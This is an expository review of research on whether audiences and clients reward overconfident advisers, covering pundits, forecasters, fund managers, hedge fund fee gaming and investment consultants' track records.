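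These findings conflict with Van Zant's less than they seem to. Expecting to persuade raised private confidence by 0.23 standard deviations in Schwardmann and van der Weele's first experiment and by 0.32 in the second. In the two experiments where Van Zant found no significant effect on private confidence, the 95% confidence intervals extend to 0.35 and 0.33. Van Zant's results are therefore compatible both with no self-deception and with as much as there was in Munich. In the experiment with weights, participants who could earn money by looking expert gave somewhat narrower ranges in private, though this could easily have been chance.

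The tasks also differed in ways that would make self-deception more useful in Munich. Schwardmann and van der Weele's candidates sat opposite the people they had to convince, who could watch for signs of doubt. Van Zant's advisers sent a number over the internet, which would look the same whether or not they believed it. It is probably also easier to deceive yourself about your intelligence than about the price of a stock. Finally, the Munich participants showed overplacement, and overprecision about stocks may respond differently.

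An experiment could test these explanations by having people sell the same forecasts either in person or by text, and rewarding them for honest private estimates before and after the sale. If people deceive themselves to persuade others, private confidence should rise more among those who expect to meet the client. In that case, a fund manager who spends years pitching to investors in person might believe the pitch, while an anonymous online forecaster would know he was exaggerating.

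### Advisers who feel overlooked

*Neural computations underpinning the strategic management of influence in advice giving* (Hertz, Palminteri and colleagues, 2017) studied how advisers react when a client prefers a rival. The experiment is a game in which a client tries to find a coin hidden in a black or a white urn. Each round, the client first chooses one of two advisers. Both advisers then see a grid of black and white squares for half a second. The proportion of black squares is the probability that the coin is in the black urn. Each adviser names an urn and rates his confidence on a five-step scale, and the client opens the urn the chosen adviser named.

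The client chooses an adviser before hearing that round's advice, so sounding sure can only help an adviser win later rounds. Both advisers can impress the client this way, because the client hears both every round. The grid also gives the true probability, so the researchers can measure how far an adviser's stated confidence exceeds what the evidence supports.

In the main experiments, 119 people advised a computerised client in competition with a computerised rival. On average they overstated their confidence, and did so more when the client had chosen the rival. They exaggerated most when the client had ignored them even though their recent advice had been better than the rival's. The same pattern appeared when people played the client and both advisers. *Blend in or stand out*, a study of social anxiety that used a similar game, also reports replicating earlier results.

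Just over half of the 119 advisers received the same pay no matter how often the client chose them, which suggests that money was not their only motive. Van Zant's advisers, by contrast, inflated their confidence only when they could earn money by doing so. But they had no rival, and people may care more about being chosen when the client could choose someone else.

Instead of becoming bolder when ignored, about a third of the participants in Hertz and colleagues' experiments stated more confidence when the client had chosen them and less when the client had not. This was somewhat more common among people who worried about what others thought of them.

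An adviser who wants influence may have good reason to state more confidence when he is ignored. In *Optimal Reporting of Predictions*, Bayarri and DeGroot (1989) analysed experts who want a decision maker to give their opinions as much weight as possible. The decision maker adjusts that weight once the outcome is known. Bayarri and DeGroot point out that such experts may not report their predictions honestly.

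A simple example shows why. Suppose a client divides her trust between two advisers. After each outcome, she multiplies each adviser's share of her trust by the probability he gave to what actually happened, and then rescales the shares so that they add up to 1. One adviser always says "50%". The other believes that an event has an 80% chance of happening, and his current share of the client's trust is *w*. To make his expected share after the outcome as large as possible, he should state the probability

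*q* = 1/2 + 1/(6*w*), or 100% if the formula gives more than that.

If the adviser has a third or less of the client's trust, he should claim to be certain. With half, he should say "83%". With nearly all of it, he should say "67%", which is less than he believes. He should state his true belief only if his share is exactly five-ninths. An adviser whom the client mostly ignores has little to lose by being wrong and a lot to gain from a striking success, while the opposite is true of the client's favourite.

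This client learns every outcome and applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence. Her only mistake is to take the advisers' statements at face value. Even so, advisers gain little by exaggerating. An adviser with a third of her trust can expect a share of 40% if he claims certainty and 38.9% if he is honest. The incentive can be stronger in forecasting contests where the most accurate forecaster gets disproportionate attention (*Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies*, 2015).

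The reaction that Hertz and colleagues observed may also help explain why punishment failed in Van Zant's experiment. Clients there bought from the average adviser in only three of the first nine rounds. An adviser cannot tell whether a client stayed away because of a confident mistake or because the client wanted somebody bolder. If advisers usually respond to rejection by sounding surer, clients who leave to punish overconfidence can encourage it, so they may have to tell the adviser why they are leaving.

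### An illustrative model of market selection

The following model of market selection uses invented numbers to illustrate how quickly overconfident advisers could take over a market and what could stop them.

Suppose that overconfident advisers start with 10% of customers, and equally accurate but cautious advisers have the other 90%. In each round, the overconfident advisers' customer retention rate is 1.1 times that of the cautious advisers. The ratio of their customers to the cautious advisers' customers starts at 1 to 9 and grows by a factor of 1.1 per round. The two groups have equal numbers of customers after n rounds, where 1.1ⁿ = 9, so n is about 23. After another 23 rounds, the overconfident advisers have about 90% of customers.

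Suppose that customers sometimes discover that an overconfident adviser was wrong, and that he loses 20% of his business each time, beyond what a cautious adviser would lose for the same mistake. If this happens in a fraction *q* of rounds, the growth factor falls to 1.1 × (1 − 0.2*q*). This is below 1 only when *q* is more than about 0.45, so overconfident advisers lose ground only if customers catch them in an error in more than about 45% of rounds.

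Both results depend heavily on the assumed 10% advantage:

| Extra custom kept per round | Rounds to grow from 10% to half if no errors come to light | Rounds with an exposed error needed to cancel the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 111 | 10% |
| 5% | 45 | 24% |
| 10% | 23 | 45% |
| 20% | 12 | 83% |

Customers could not reach the threshold of 45% of rounds in the earlier example, because both forecasters were right 60% of the time. Even if customers noticed every mistake, they would expose an error in only 40% of rounds, and the bold forecaster would still gain about 1% per round on the cautious one. To cancel his advantage, customers would have to withdraw 23% of their business after each mistake instead of 20%. If they noticed only half of his mistakes, they would have to withdraw 45% of their business after each one they noticed. If they exposed an error in fewer than one round in eleven,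 no penalty would be large enough, even if he lost all his customers each time.

The penalty must also be for overconfidence, not just error. If customers take 20% of their business away from any adviser who makes an error, this does not help cautious advisers, because they are wrong just as often. Participants in the weight-guessing experiments by Sah and colleagues judged confident errors more harshly than hesitant ones, but mainly because they were simply told the true weights.

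Perhaps the most doubtful assumption is that the advantage lasts. In Radzevick and Moore's market, confidence still outweighed past errors in the later rounds, but Van Zant's simulated client rewarded confidence only in the opening round, before the adviser had a record. With clients like that, overconfident advisers would gain an early advantage and then lose it. They could still do well in a market with a steady supply of new customers who do not know their record.

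The model also assumes that cautious advisers stay cautious. The rising precision in Radzevick and Moore's market suggests they might instead copy their more successful rivals, in which case overconfidence would spread faster than the model predicts. But the advantage of sounding sure could shrink as more advisers do it, because it would no longer make them stand out.

A round in the model is the interval at which customers reconsider whom they listen to. Readers of a weekly column might do that every week, so 23 rounds would take less than six months. If a pension fund reviews its managers every three years, the same change would take 69 years, longer than any of the managers' careers.

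## Media audiences and pundits

Readers and viewers can drop a pundit as soon as he disappoints them, so he should lose his audience quickly if people notice his mistakes. But to find out how often pundits are wrong, somebody has to record their predictions and wait to see what happens. The psychologist Philip Tetlock began doing this with political experts in the mid-1980s. His book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) is the main source of the claim that the media favour overconfident experts.

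### Two decades of expert forecasts

Tetlock recruited 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living, including journalists, academics and government analysts, and promised them anonymity. His questions included whether Gorbachev would fall in a coup and whether Canada would break up, according to a New Yorker review by Louis Menand quoted in The Scholar's Stage's *The Limits of Expertise* (2014).

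Questions usually had three possible answers. *Expert Political judgment*, a web summary with the same title as the book, gives the example of economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. The expert divided ten points among the three, so seven points for an answer meant a probability of 70%.

Accounts of the study differ on its size. *The Predictive Power of Political Pundits* (Metaxas and Leigh, 2013) gives 27,450 judgments, while Menand gives 82,361 forecasts. Both figures probably describe the same data. Three times 27,450 is 82,350, so the larger figure seems to count every probability and the smaller one every question that an expert answered. (The remaining 11 could come from questions that did not have exactly three possible answers.) The smaller figure is the better guide to how much evidence there is, because two of the three probabilities determine the third.

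Tetlock scored the experts on calibration and on what he called discrimination, which means giving higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that don't. He compared them with an imaginary chimp that gives each of three possible answers an equal chance. The chimp cannot discriminate, but it is perfectly calibrated if each answer is right a third of the time. According to Metaxas and Leigh, the experts beat the chimp on discrimination, lost to it on calibration, and came out slightly ahead when Tetlock combined the two scores. Gardner and Tetlock (2011), in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*, add that the average expert did slightly worse than a rule that always predicts more of the same.

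Overconfidence was a large part of the problem. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that when experts were 90% confident of something, it happened about 70% of the time. Some did far worse. In a newspaper article about the project, Tetlock described "boomsters", who gave an average of 65% to rosy ten-year scenarios that came true 15% of the time, and "doomsters", who gave 70% to bleak ones that came true 12% of the time. Always saying "65%" for the rosy scenarios would give an expected Brier score of 0.38, and always saying "70%" for the bleak ones would give 0.44. Both are much worse than the 0.25 for always saying "50%".

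The experts' accuracy depended on their style of thinking, and little on their politics or qualifications. Tetlock described two styles, using animals borrowed from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. "Hedgehogs" know one big thing, such as the power of free markets or the coming environmental collapse, and apply it everywhere. "Foxes" know many small things, take ideas from different traditions and readily admit doubts. Most experts fall somewhere between the two. Foxes did better on both calibration and discrimination.

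Hedgehogs also learned less from their mistakes. Tetlock used the probabilities the experts had stated to calculate how far Bayes' rule required them to change their views after each outcome. LeCompte reports in his review of the book that foxes made 59% of the required change after a failed forecast and 60% after a successful one, while hedgehogs made only 19% after a failure and 80% after a success. A hedgehog with equally informative successes and failures would therefore grow more confident over time, even if no audience rewarded his confidence.

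Hedgehogs might still be worth hearing if their bold forecasts proved spectacularly right often enough. Tetlock tried giving extra credit for correct forecasts at the extremes and partial credit for near misses. According to LeCompte, only implausibly generous adjustments closed the gap.

### Are famous experts worse forecasters?

The popular version of Tetlock's finding about fame, as given in CNN Money's *Ditch the 'Experts'* (2006), is that the more famous the experts were, the worse they performed. Other accounts are more cautious. LeCompte reports a positive correlation between overconfidence and media prominence. Metaxas and Leigh point out that Tetlock tested whether experts with more Google hits differed in accuracy and found no evidence that they did.

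Both findings can be true, because an expert who states extreme probabilities will tend to lose points for calibration but may gain some for discrimination. Famous experts could therefore be more overconfident than obscure ones without having worse scores overall. None of these accounts gives the size of the correlation, which is another reason not to repeat the blunt version. The market argument relies on the correlation between fame and overconfidence, since it requires only that markets reward confidence.

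Tetlock thinks fame and overconfidence are correlated because the media select for overconfidence. He imagines a producer choosing between an expert who foresees radical Islamists seizing power in Saudi Arabia and one who weighs the arguments and expects more of the same. The producer will surely choose the first, but that expert's prediction is also more dramatic. An expert who was 99% certain that the Saudi monarchy would survive would not make better television than the careful one. Since hedgehogs overpredict change more than foxes do, producers who only wanted drama would still end up with overconfident guests.

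Fame could also make people overconfident. Pundits who have to sound certain on air every week may come to believe what they say, as the participants in Munich became surer of themselves when they expected to persuade an employer. Or thinking style may explain both fame and overconfidence. Hedgehogs would then be overconfident even if they weren't famous, and the media would seek them out because a simple theory makes a good sound bite.

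Tetlock's experts gave their probabilities privately and anonymously, so they were not inflating them for viewers at the time. Some hedgehogs said they made bold public forecasts to win over reporters who wanted sound bites, but LeCompte notes that this motive was unrelated to accuracy and to whether an expert was a hedgehog or a fox. Deliberate exaggeration is therefore unlikely to explain most of the overconfidence Tetlock measured. This evidence does not show which experts were always overconfident and which became so through fame. To find out, researchers would have to measure experts' calibration before any of them became famous and again afterwards.

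If hedgehogs are overconfident before they become famous, the media could reduce the overconfidence audiences hear by inviting different guests. But if fame makes them overconfident, the new guests would eventually become overconfident too.

### Baseball predictions on Twitter

Producers choose which political experts viewers see, so Tetlock's results cannot show whether the audience itself prefers confidence. Smith and Wooten (2013), in *Pundits*, studied sports predictions on Twitter, where there are no producers. Sports predictions are also easier to check because games end, while someone who recommends a stock can always say that it needs more time.

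Starting a week before the 2012 baseball playoffs, Smith and Wooten collected every tweet that mentioned a team by its name, nickname or city. A program searched these tweets, over a billion in all, for patterns of words and extracted 1.6 million predictions. They measured confidence by the strength of the wording, using an existing ranking of verbs. "The Bears will destroy the Dogs" counted as confident, and "the Bears will beat the Dogs" did not.

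The researchers treated Twitter users who claimed sports expertise in their profiles as pundits. They classed pundits with verified accounts, which Twitter gave to well-known people, as professionals and the rest as amateurs. They estimated how an account's number of followers varied with its accuracy and confidence, allowing for the account's age, how often it tweeted and how much it engaged with other users. The hit rates in the table come from *For pundits its better to be confident* (2013), a press account of the research.

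| | Professionals | Amateurs |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions that were right | 47% | 45% |
| Extra followers associated with perfect accuracy | 3.5% | 7% |
| Extra followers associated with consistent confidence | almost 17% | almost 20% |

The contrast is greater than the percentages suggest, because anyone can use confident words like "destroy", while predicting every game correctly is impossible. On these figures, a professional who went from getting 47% of predictions right to 57% would gain well under 1% more followers.

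Smith and Wooten conclude from the amateurs' results that the demand for confidence comes from audiences. Amateurs have no network or newspaper to tell them how to sound, and users decide for themselves whom to follow. If only editors liked confidence, confident amateurs would have no advantage, but theirs was slightly larger than the professionals'. This is good evidence that the demand does not depend on editors. Smith and Wooten also reject the idea that the media want confident pundits, but the amateurs' results do not show that editors have no such preference. The inference from amateurs to audiences may also be weaker today, because social media platforms now choose much of what users see and so act as a kind of editor for amateurs too.

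There are other reasons to doubt that confidence caused the popularity. Accounts gain followers over years, but the predictions came from a few weeks of one season, so Smith and Wooten have to assume that an account's wording during the playoffs matched its earlier wording. Having many followers may also make people write more boldly.

The comparison with accuracy also relies on short records. Among the verified accounts that Smith and Wooten list as examples, the most active made 39 predictions and the least active nine. Luck has a large influence on accuracy over so few predictions, and users who had followed an account for years could not have chosen it for its luck in October 2012. If hardly anyone can predict baseball much better than a coin toss, there was also little skill for users to reward. The small return to accuracy may therefore reflect the difficulty of predicting baseball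 more than audiences' indifference to accuracy.

Verbs are also a crude measure of confidence. "Destroy" suggests a big win, but a pundit can be certain of a narrow one. The word is also lively, and fans use it about their own teams, so followers may have liked the style or the loyalty rather than the confidence. Still, these pundits were right less than half the time, so any who sounded sure of their picks were overconfident, and this did not keep them from being popular.

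In both groups, the more accurate members had more followers. Even with these weaknesses, the study doesn't support the idea that audiences prefer pundits who are wrong.

### Twenty predictions in 32 hours

Pundits on two Australian television programmes made very few testable predictions, although bold predictions should be common if audiences reward confidence this much. Metaxas and Leigh read transcripts of the Sunday political programmes *Insiders* and *Meet the Press* for the three months before the 2007 and 2010 federal elections, looking for predictions by non-politicians that events could prove wrong. They found 20 in about 32 hours of television, or one every 96 minutes. The 15 on *Insiders* took up 45 seconds altogether.

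Thirteen of the 20 Australian predictions were right, a better rate than that of the pundits on *The McLaughlin Group*, an American talk show. Metaxas and Leigh cite a count by the statistician Nate Silver in which as many of that show's predictions were right as wrong. But the Australian predictions were often easy or unimportant. Six of the 15 on *Insiders* were about when the prime minister would call the election, and one journalist earned a point for predicting that a politician would stand again for his seat. The party strategists on *Meet the Press* predicted only things that would please their parties.

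The rest of the time, pundits said things like "who knows?", "could be" and "wait and see". One advised viewers to "watch Canning", a seat where a well-known Labor candidate was standing. She lost, but the seat swung 2.62% towards her, while Western Australia as a whole swung 3.15% against Labor. Metaxas and Leigh could not decide whether the pundit had been right. In September 2007 the journalist Paul Kelly argued at length that John Howard would stay on as prime minister until the election, then added that "you can't rule out the possibility that something might happen".

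Metaxas and Leigh suspect that experience had taught pundits like Kelly how uncertain politics is, and they describe the pundits' behaviour as closer to that of foxes than of hedgehogs. If they are right, the programmes are a counterexample to the market argument. Kelly appeared in all 13 episodes of *Insiders* in their 2007 sample, so hedging did not cost him his place. (They had classed Kelly himself as a hedgehog, which shows how subjective the labels are. It may also show that a man with one big idea can still be careful about what he predicts.)

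The hedges could also let speakers sound authoritative without risk. A transcript doesn't record tone of voice or posture, and Tenney and colleagues found that a confident manner stayed appealing even after bad results. Kelly gave several strong reasons why Howard would stay before allowing that he might go. A viewer could easily remember this as a confident prediction if Howard stayed, or as a shrewd warning if he went.

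Viewers can score a pundit's honest hedges for accuracy, but not evasive ones. A pundit who says there is a 70% chance that Howard will stay is admitting doubt, but after fifty such statements a viewer can compare the probabilities with what happened. The viewer can't do this with fifty statements that something "can't be ruled out", because they are consistent with any outcome.

### How a failed prediction survives

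A wrong prediction can damage a pundit's reputation only if people agree on what he predicted, when it should have happened by, and how sure he was. If he gave no deadline, he can say that the event is still coming. If he described the event vaguely, he can say that something close enough happened. And if he only said "probably", he can say that this case was one of the exceptions.

Even a precise probability partly protects a forecaster from being discredited by a single result. Before the 2012 American election, Silver gave Barack Obama a 75% chance of winning and, when a television pundit criticised the forecast, offered to bet $1,000 for charity on it. If Obama had lost, Silver could have said, correctly, that things with a 25% chance happen a quarter of the time. Four years later, according to Tetlock, the best political experts gave Hillary Clinton about a 70% chance and the most overconfident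 gave her 95% or 98%. The second group got much worse Brier scores because she lost, but they would have got the better ones if she had won, so a viewer can't judge from one election which group to trust.

Experts who do make definite predictions have many excuses when they are wrong. LeCompte lists seven that Tetlock heard, among them that an unlikely shock had intervened, that the forecast had almost come true, that only the timing was off, and that it had been the right mistake to make. In *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, the opening chapter of his book, Tetlock finds several in the debate over the invasion of Iraq. When no weapons of mass destruction turned up, some supporters of the invasion said that searchers would still find them, while others said that it had been prudent to overestimate the danger. Hedgehogs relied on such excuses more than foxes did.

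Many experts also misremembered what they had predicted. For six of his topics, Tetlock asked them to recall their original probabilities before he showed them the record. They tended to remember giving higher probabilities to what had since happened than they actually had, and to remember their rivals giving lower ones. An expert may therefore sincerely misreport his record, and viewers who keep no notes are unlikely to remember it better.

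In Metaxas and Leigh's Australian sample, guests made a checkable prediction that turned out to be wrong in only six of 107 television appearances. In the illustrative model of market selection above, overconfident advisers keep 10% more of their customers each round, and no penalty can offset that advantage unless customers expose an error in at least one round in eleven. If a round is one television appearance, six in 107 is too few, even if viewers noticed every mistake.

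Programmes could change this by demanding predictions. *The McLaughlin Group* ended every week with a forecast from each panellist, so Silver had forecasts to count. In the closing segment of *Insiders*, panellists were asked for "observations or predictions", and only one of the 15 predictions on the programme came from that segment. Metaxas and Leigh suggest that the host should insist on predictions that can be proved wrong.

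### Audiences that want something else

The economist Robin Hanson, replying to Gardner and Tetlock, argues that forecasting is only a small part of a pundit's job. People enjoy clever commentary, want to discuss the same few well-known commentators their friends discuss, and like to associate with impressive people who share their views. A hedgehog serves all these purposes well because everybody knows what he stands for. Hanson says a journalist told him that a large media firm in Washington had begun to collect pundits' track records but abandoned the project, supposedly because readers weren't interested.

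Tetlock partly agrees. He told WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* that punditry resembles a team sport, in which producers set an entertaining liberal hedgehog against an entertaining conservative one. In a passage that appears in From the Heart of Europe's *Everyone's an Expert*, Menand describes pundits as sellers of "solidarity" goods, whose predictions exist to make their own side feel good. A partisan can enjoy hearing that the other side's policy is bound to fail, whether or not it later does.

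John Cochrane, another economist in the same exchange, defends hedgehogs as advisers. Tetlock asked experts what would happen, while economists mostly try to work out what difference a policy would make. For that purpose, Cochrane thinks it helps to stick to a few principles and ignore distractions. He cites Milton Friedman, who correctly argued in 1968 that continued inflation would not bring unemployment down. If Cochrane is right, a viewer who wants to understand a tax proposal could sensibly prefer a hedgehog who is poor at predicting elections.

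But Cochrane chose his hedgehogs after seeing who had been right. Tetlock told WNYC Studios that hedgehogs made a disproportionate share of the most far-sighted predictions of the past half-century but were still less accurate on average than foxes. Winston Churchill recognised early how dangerous Hitler was, but he also compared Gandhi to Hitler. A viewer choosing a hedgehog today cannot know which of his confident judgments will prove right. And when two hedgehogs with opposite theories debate a policy on television, at least one is misleading the audience about its effects.

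If Hanson is right, viewers are not using confidence as a stand-in for accuracy, so the second step of the market argument fails for them. Confident pundits still attract the audience, though, and what people hear is just as overconfident. Viewers' motives would matter if someone published good track records, because those who had mistaken confidence for accuracy should then switch to better forecasters, while those who wanted entertainment should not. Tetlock expects at least some to switch, since he doubts that people realise how much accuracy they are giving up. Hanson's story of the abandoned project suggests otherwise, but it is second-hand, and the firm seems to have given up before readers had the records to use.

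### Stock tips and the people who buy them

Some viewers do act on what they hear. Jim Cramer recommends stocks on *Mad Money*, a television show lively enough to count as entertainment. *Market Madness* (Engelberg, Sasseville and Williams, 2009) found that by the morning after he recommended them, stocks had risen over 3% more than they normally would have, and those of the smallest fifth of companies 6.7% more. The rise was larger when more wealthy people had watched, while the number of low-income viewers made no difference. Viewers were evidently investing on his advice, and they seem unlikely to have done so for amusement or solidarity alone.

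According to the abstract of the published version of *Market Madness*, the overnight gains in Cramer's picks reversed over the next few months. A viewer who bought when the market opened paid the higher price and then lost the difference. Smith and Wooten mention that some investors made a strategy of betting against the picks after the initial jump.

These studies measure how much attention Cramer's advice received, but not whether his confidence attracted it, since there was no equally famous but hesitant presenter to compare him with. They do show how advice can distort the evidence people use to judge it. A viewer who checked the price the next morning would see that the stock had risen as Cramer predicted, but it had risen because he recommended it. To judge the recommendation, the viewer would have had to wait months and separate the stock's performance from that of the whole market.

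Cramer made his best-known mistake in March 2008, when he told viewers that the investment bank Bear Stearns was "fine" and that they should not move their money. The bank collapsed within a week. His show stayed on the air, and he later explained that being too negative might have caused a mass panic, which is a version of the right-mistake excuse.

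## Clients of fund managers and financial advisers

Fund managers' clients regularly receive results in numbers, which a pundit's audience rarely does. They also have money at stake, and they can compare the manager's returns with a benchmark, such as an index of share prices, that shows what they could have earned without the manager. If any buyers of advice can tell good advisers from bad ones, these clients should be able to. But returns depend on both skill and luck, and it can take a manager's whole career to separate the two.

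### How long it takes to see skill

Suppose a manager beats her benchmark by an average of 2 percentage points a year, which would be very valuable to a pension fund. Her results vary around that average with a standard deviation of 6 points a year. After *n* years, the standard error, which measures the uncertainty in her average result, is 6/√*n*. By a common rule of thumb, an edge is convincing once it is twice the standard error. That happens when 2 = 2 × 6/√*n*, or after 36 years.

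Even then, her actual record has a 50% chance of falling short of the threshold, because bad luck is as likely as good. The table compares her with the benchmark and with an unskilled rival who matches the benchmark on average and whose results vary as much as hers.

| Years of returns | Standard error (points a year) | Chance that she trails the benchmark | Chance that she trails the unskilled rival |
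|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 37% | 41% |
| 3 | 3.5 | 28% | 34% |
| 10 | 1.9 | 15% | 23% |
| 36 | 1.0 | 2% | 8% |

A client who compares the two after three years and hires the one with the better record will make the wrong choice about a third of the time.

Identifying skilled managers is harder if they are rare. Suppose one manager in ten has this edge and the rest have none. Of the managers who beat the benchmark by more than 5 points a year over three years, only about 22% are skilled, and as a group they will go on to beat it by less than half a point a year, far less than their past returns would suggest. Hiring one of them is still better than choosing at random, which would gain the client a fifth of a point a year on average.

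### Imitating skill with a hidden risk

These calculations assume that managers don't make their records look better than they are. *Hedge Fund Wizards* (Foster and Young, 2007) describes a fictional manager, Oz, who does make a record look better than it is. Oz raises $100 million for a hedge fund, a type of lightly regulated investment fund that often doesn't tell clients what it owns. The fund aims to beat a 4% benchmark by 10 percentage points.

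Oz finds an event that investors think has a 10% chance of happening within a year, such as a stock market crash or a severe hurricane in Florida. He then sells 110 million options at 10 cents each, and each option pays a dollar if the event happens. With the $11 million from the sale and his clients' money, he buys $110 million of Treasury bills to cover what he might owe and spends the remaining $1 million on computers and staff.

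If the event doesn't happen, the fund gains 15.4% before expenses and Oz makes over $3 million in fees. If it does happen, the clients lose almost everything. If Oz repeats the trick every year, there is a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that the event won't happen in the first five years and Oz will look exceptionally skilled.

Although every number in Oz's record is true, the record misleads clients because five steady years suggest that next year's return will be about the same, when there is still a one-in-ten chance of ruin. An interval that is too narrow encourages the same mistake, but with the record, Oz doesn't have to say how confident he is.

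*The Hedge Fund Game* (2007), a working paper by the same two economists, proves that this kind of imitation is always possible when clients see only returns. An unskilled manager can match a skilled one who beats the benchmark by 10% every year, and his fund's chance of surviving is at least 1/1.1, or about 91%, each year and 38.6% over ten years. He doesn't need to know how the skilled manager makes money, since he copies only the results. If the options he sells are fairly priced, the money from selling them only offsets the risk of collapse, so on average he adds nothing.

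An unskilled manager who imitates a skilled one still gets paid. Many hedge funds charge 2% of the fund each year plus 20% of any gains above a benchmark. Foster and Young calculate that, on these terms, a skilled manager who starts with a $100 million fund would earn over $80 million in ten years, while the imitator could expect over $40 million, even after allowing for the chance of collapse.

### Why changing the fees does not help

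Foster and Young examine four proposals to fix this by changing how managers are paid. Paying the bonus only when the fund exceeds its previous peak would not stop the imitator from collecting it, because his fund sets a new peak every year until it collapses. If the bonus is instead held back for ten years, by their formula he still has a 38.6% chance of collecting about $43 million at the end, on top of his annual management fees.

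Clients could also insist that the manager invest his own money in the fund. The imitator loses nothing on average by agreeing, since his strategy is a fair bet, and he may be able to offset the risk with private trades.

Any fine for bad results that is large enough to drive away imitators also drives away skilled managers. Suppose a manager has to set aside $1 million for a year as security against losses. A skilled manager could have earned an extra $100,000 by investing that money herself, so she will take the job only if the fee is higher than that. An imitator has a one-in-eleven chance of losing the $1 million, which costs him $90,909 on average. He collects the fee only if the fund survives, so a $100,000 fee is also worth $90,909 to him on average, and he breaks even at the same fee as the skilled manager.

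*Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers* (2010), the published version of the argument, concludes that no pay scheme can separate skilled from unskilled managers based on returns alone. Clients also need to see what managers own and how they invest.

The proof shows what managers could do, but not how many do it. Foster and Young think most hedge funds are probably less cynical than Oz, though they say the logic of his strategy, a high chance of good returns and a small chance of terrible ones, is common. They warn that unskilled managers could drive out skilled ones unless the skilled managers find a way to prove their skill other than through returns. Clients also have to look for signs of skill other than returns.

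### What large investors reward

Plan sponsors, the organisations behind pension plans, endowments and similar funds, hand most of their money to outside managers. They have more expertise than the average saver and often pay for advice on whom to hire. Amit Goyal and Sunil Wahal studied 3,400 of them between 1994 and 2003 in *The Selection and Termination of Investment Managers by Plan Sponsors* (2008). The sponsors tended to hire managers who had recently beaten their benchmarks by a wide margin, but those managers did not go on to beat their benchmarks after being hired. LeCompte, summarising an earlier draft, reports that managers of domestic shares beat their benchmarks by 12.0% over the three years before they were hired and by 0.7% over the three years after.

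Sponsors that replaced one manager with another would have earned about as much by keeping the old one, according to the published abstract. AZ Big Media reports Wahal as saying that they would have earned more, but the abstract is the safer source. Changing managers also costs money, which these sponsors did not recover through higher returns.

Another estimate, by Stewart and colleagues and reported in Institutional Investor, put the total loss from switching managers at $20 billion a year. They found that the previous year's star managers typically attracted almost twice as much new money as the laggards, then trailed them by 1.9 percentage points a year over the next three years.

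Judging a hiring decision also requires knowing who else the sponsor could have hired. In *Choosing Investment Managers*, Goyal, Wahal and Yavuz (2023) compared the managers that American sponsors chose in 5,245 decisions with all the others who offered the same kind of investment at the time. A typical candidate had about a 1% chance of being hired. A manager at the 75th percentile of past performance was 29% more likely to be hired than one at the 25th, but the chance was still little more than 1%.

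Personal connections helped managers almost as much. A connection with the sponsor raised a manager's chance of being chosen by 18%, and a strong connection raised it by 69%. Sponsors chose no better among managers they were connected to than among strangers, which suggests that the connections did not help them identify good managers. The connected managers did not charge less, either.

Over three years, the managers that sponsors hired trailed the ones they had passed over by a total of 0.93%. The whole gap came from public pension plans, whose choices trailed by 1.17%. Other sponsors' choices did about as well as the alternatives. Large investors in general therefore seem to gain nothing by picking managers on these grounds, and public pension plans seem to do worse.

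### The consultants who advise them

Many sponsors pay investment consultants to tell them which managers to hire. *Picking winners?* (Jenkinson, Jones and Martinez, 2013) used annual surveys from 1999 to 2011 that showed how many consultants recommended each firm's American share funds. By 2011, the surveyed consultants had 90% of the worldwide market.

The consultants' recommendations depended partly on past returns, but more on other factors, such as their opinion of a firm's investment process and the quality of its service. Gaining recommendations from a third of the consultants typically increased a fund's size by about 10%, or $0.8 billion, within a year, and losing them reduced it by as much.

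The recommended funds did no better than the rest. Their returns were about 1% lower when every fund counted equally, with no significant difference when larger funds counted for more. Funds that had recently gained recommendations did not do better over the next year or two either, so stale advice does not fully explain the result. Jenkinson and colleagues studied only American shares, where skill may be unusually hard to find because so many people are looking for bargains, and they could not judge individual consultants. Some consultants may have been good at their jobs, but clients couldn't tell which ones because the consultants did not publish their past recommendations.

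### Chasing returns and rewarding confidence

None of these studies measured how confident managers sounded. A sponsor who hires the manager with the best three-year record is overreacting to evidence about accuracy, which is a different mistake from trusting someone because he sounds sure. The studies therefore strongly support the first step of the market argument, that buyers cannot easily judge an adviser's accuracy, but provide little evidence on the second, that buyers rely on confidence instead.

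Confidence could easily influence which fund managers pension sponsors hire. Sponsors usually invite a handful of finalists to present to their investment committee, and consultants form opinions about a firm's ideas and staff. The students in Price and Stone's study preferred an overconfident financial adviser, but a pension committee has detailed information about each candidate. To find out whether committees respond to confidence, researchers would need recordings of the presentations, including those by finalists who lost.

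Clients who chase returns might also end up with overconfident managers, even if they never hear them speak. A manager who is too sure of his best ideas will bet more on them than a cautious one. Suppose neither kind has any skill and both match the benchmark on average, but the standard deviation of annual returns relative to the benchmark is 3 percentage points for cautious managers and 9 for overconfident ones. Over three years, about 17% of the overconfident managers will beat the benchmark by an average of more than 5 points a year, compared with 0.2% of the cautious ones. If the two kinds are equally common, a client who hires from among the managers with those high returns will get an overconfident one about 99% of the time.

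The worst returns will also belong to overconfident managers, so betting heavily pays only if managers earn more from success than they lose from failure. Hedge fund fees work this way, because the manager takes a fifth of the gains and normally gives nothing back after a loss.

*Why Do Institutional Plan Sponsors Hire and Fire their Investment Managers?* reports that sponsors care more about how consistently a manager beats the index than about the margin. This preference should count against managers whose results swing wildly, but it helps managers like Oz, whose results are perfectly consistent until the fund collapses.

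### Consultants' claims about their own records

Consultants also advertise how well their recommendations have done. Cookson, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Virtual Reality?*, checked these claims using confidential data that the British financial regulator had collected from three large consultants. All three claimed that the investments they recommended had beaten the benchmark by between 1.64% and 2.51% a year. Between 2006 and 2015, the recommended investments did 0.20% a year worse than similar investments that the consultants had not recommended.

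The consultants did this without making up any results. They compared their recommendations with a market benchmark that the average investment of this kind also beat before fees. The investments they had told clients to leave beat their benchmarks by just as much. Some consultants counted only recommendations that had stayed on their lists for a minimum time, which left out failures they had quickly dropped. Some included returns from before a fund joined the database, or left out certain funds for no clear reason.

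One consultant claimed that 88% of its recommendations had beaten their benchmarks over five years, and another claimed 76%. Cookson and colleagues found that only about 52% of the recommendations beat the median investment of the same type.

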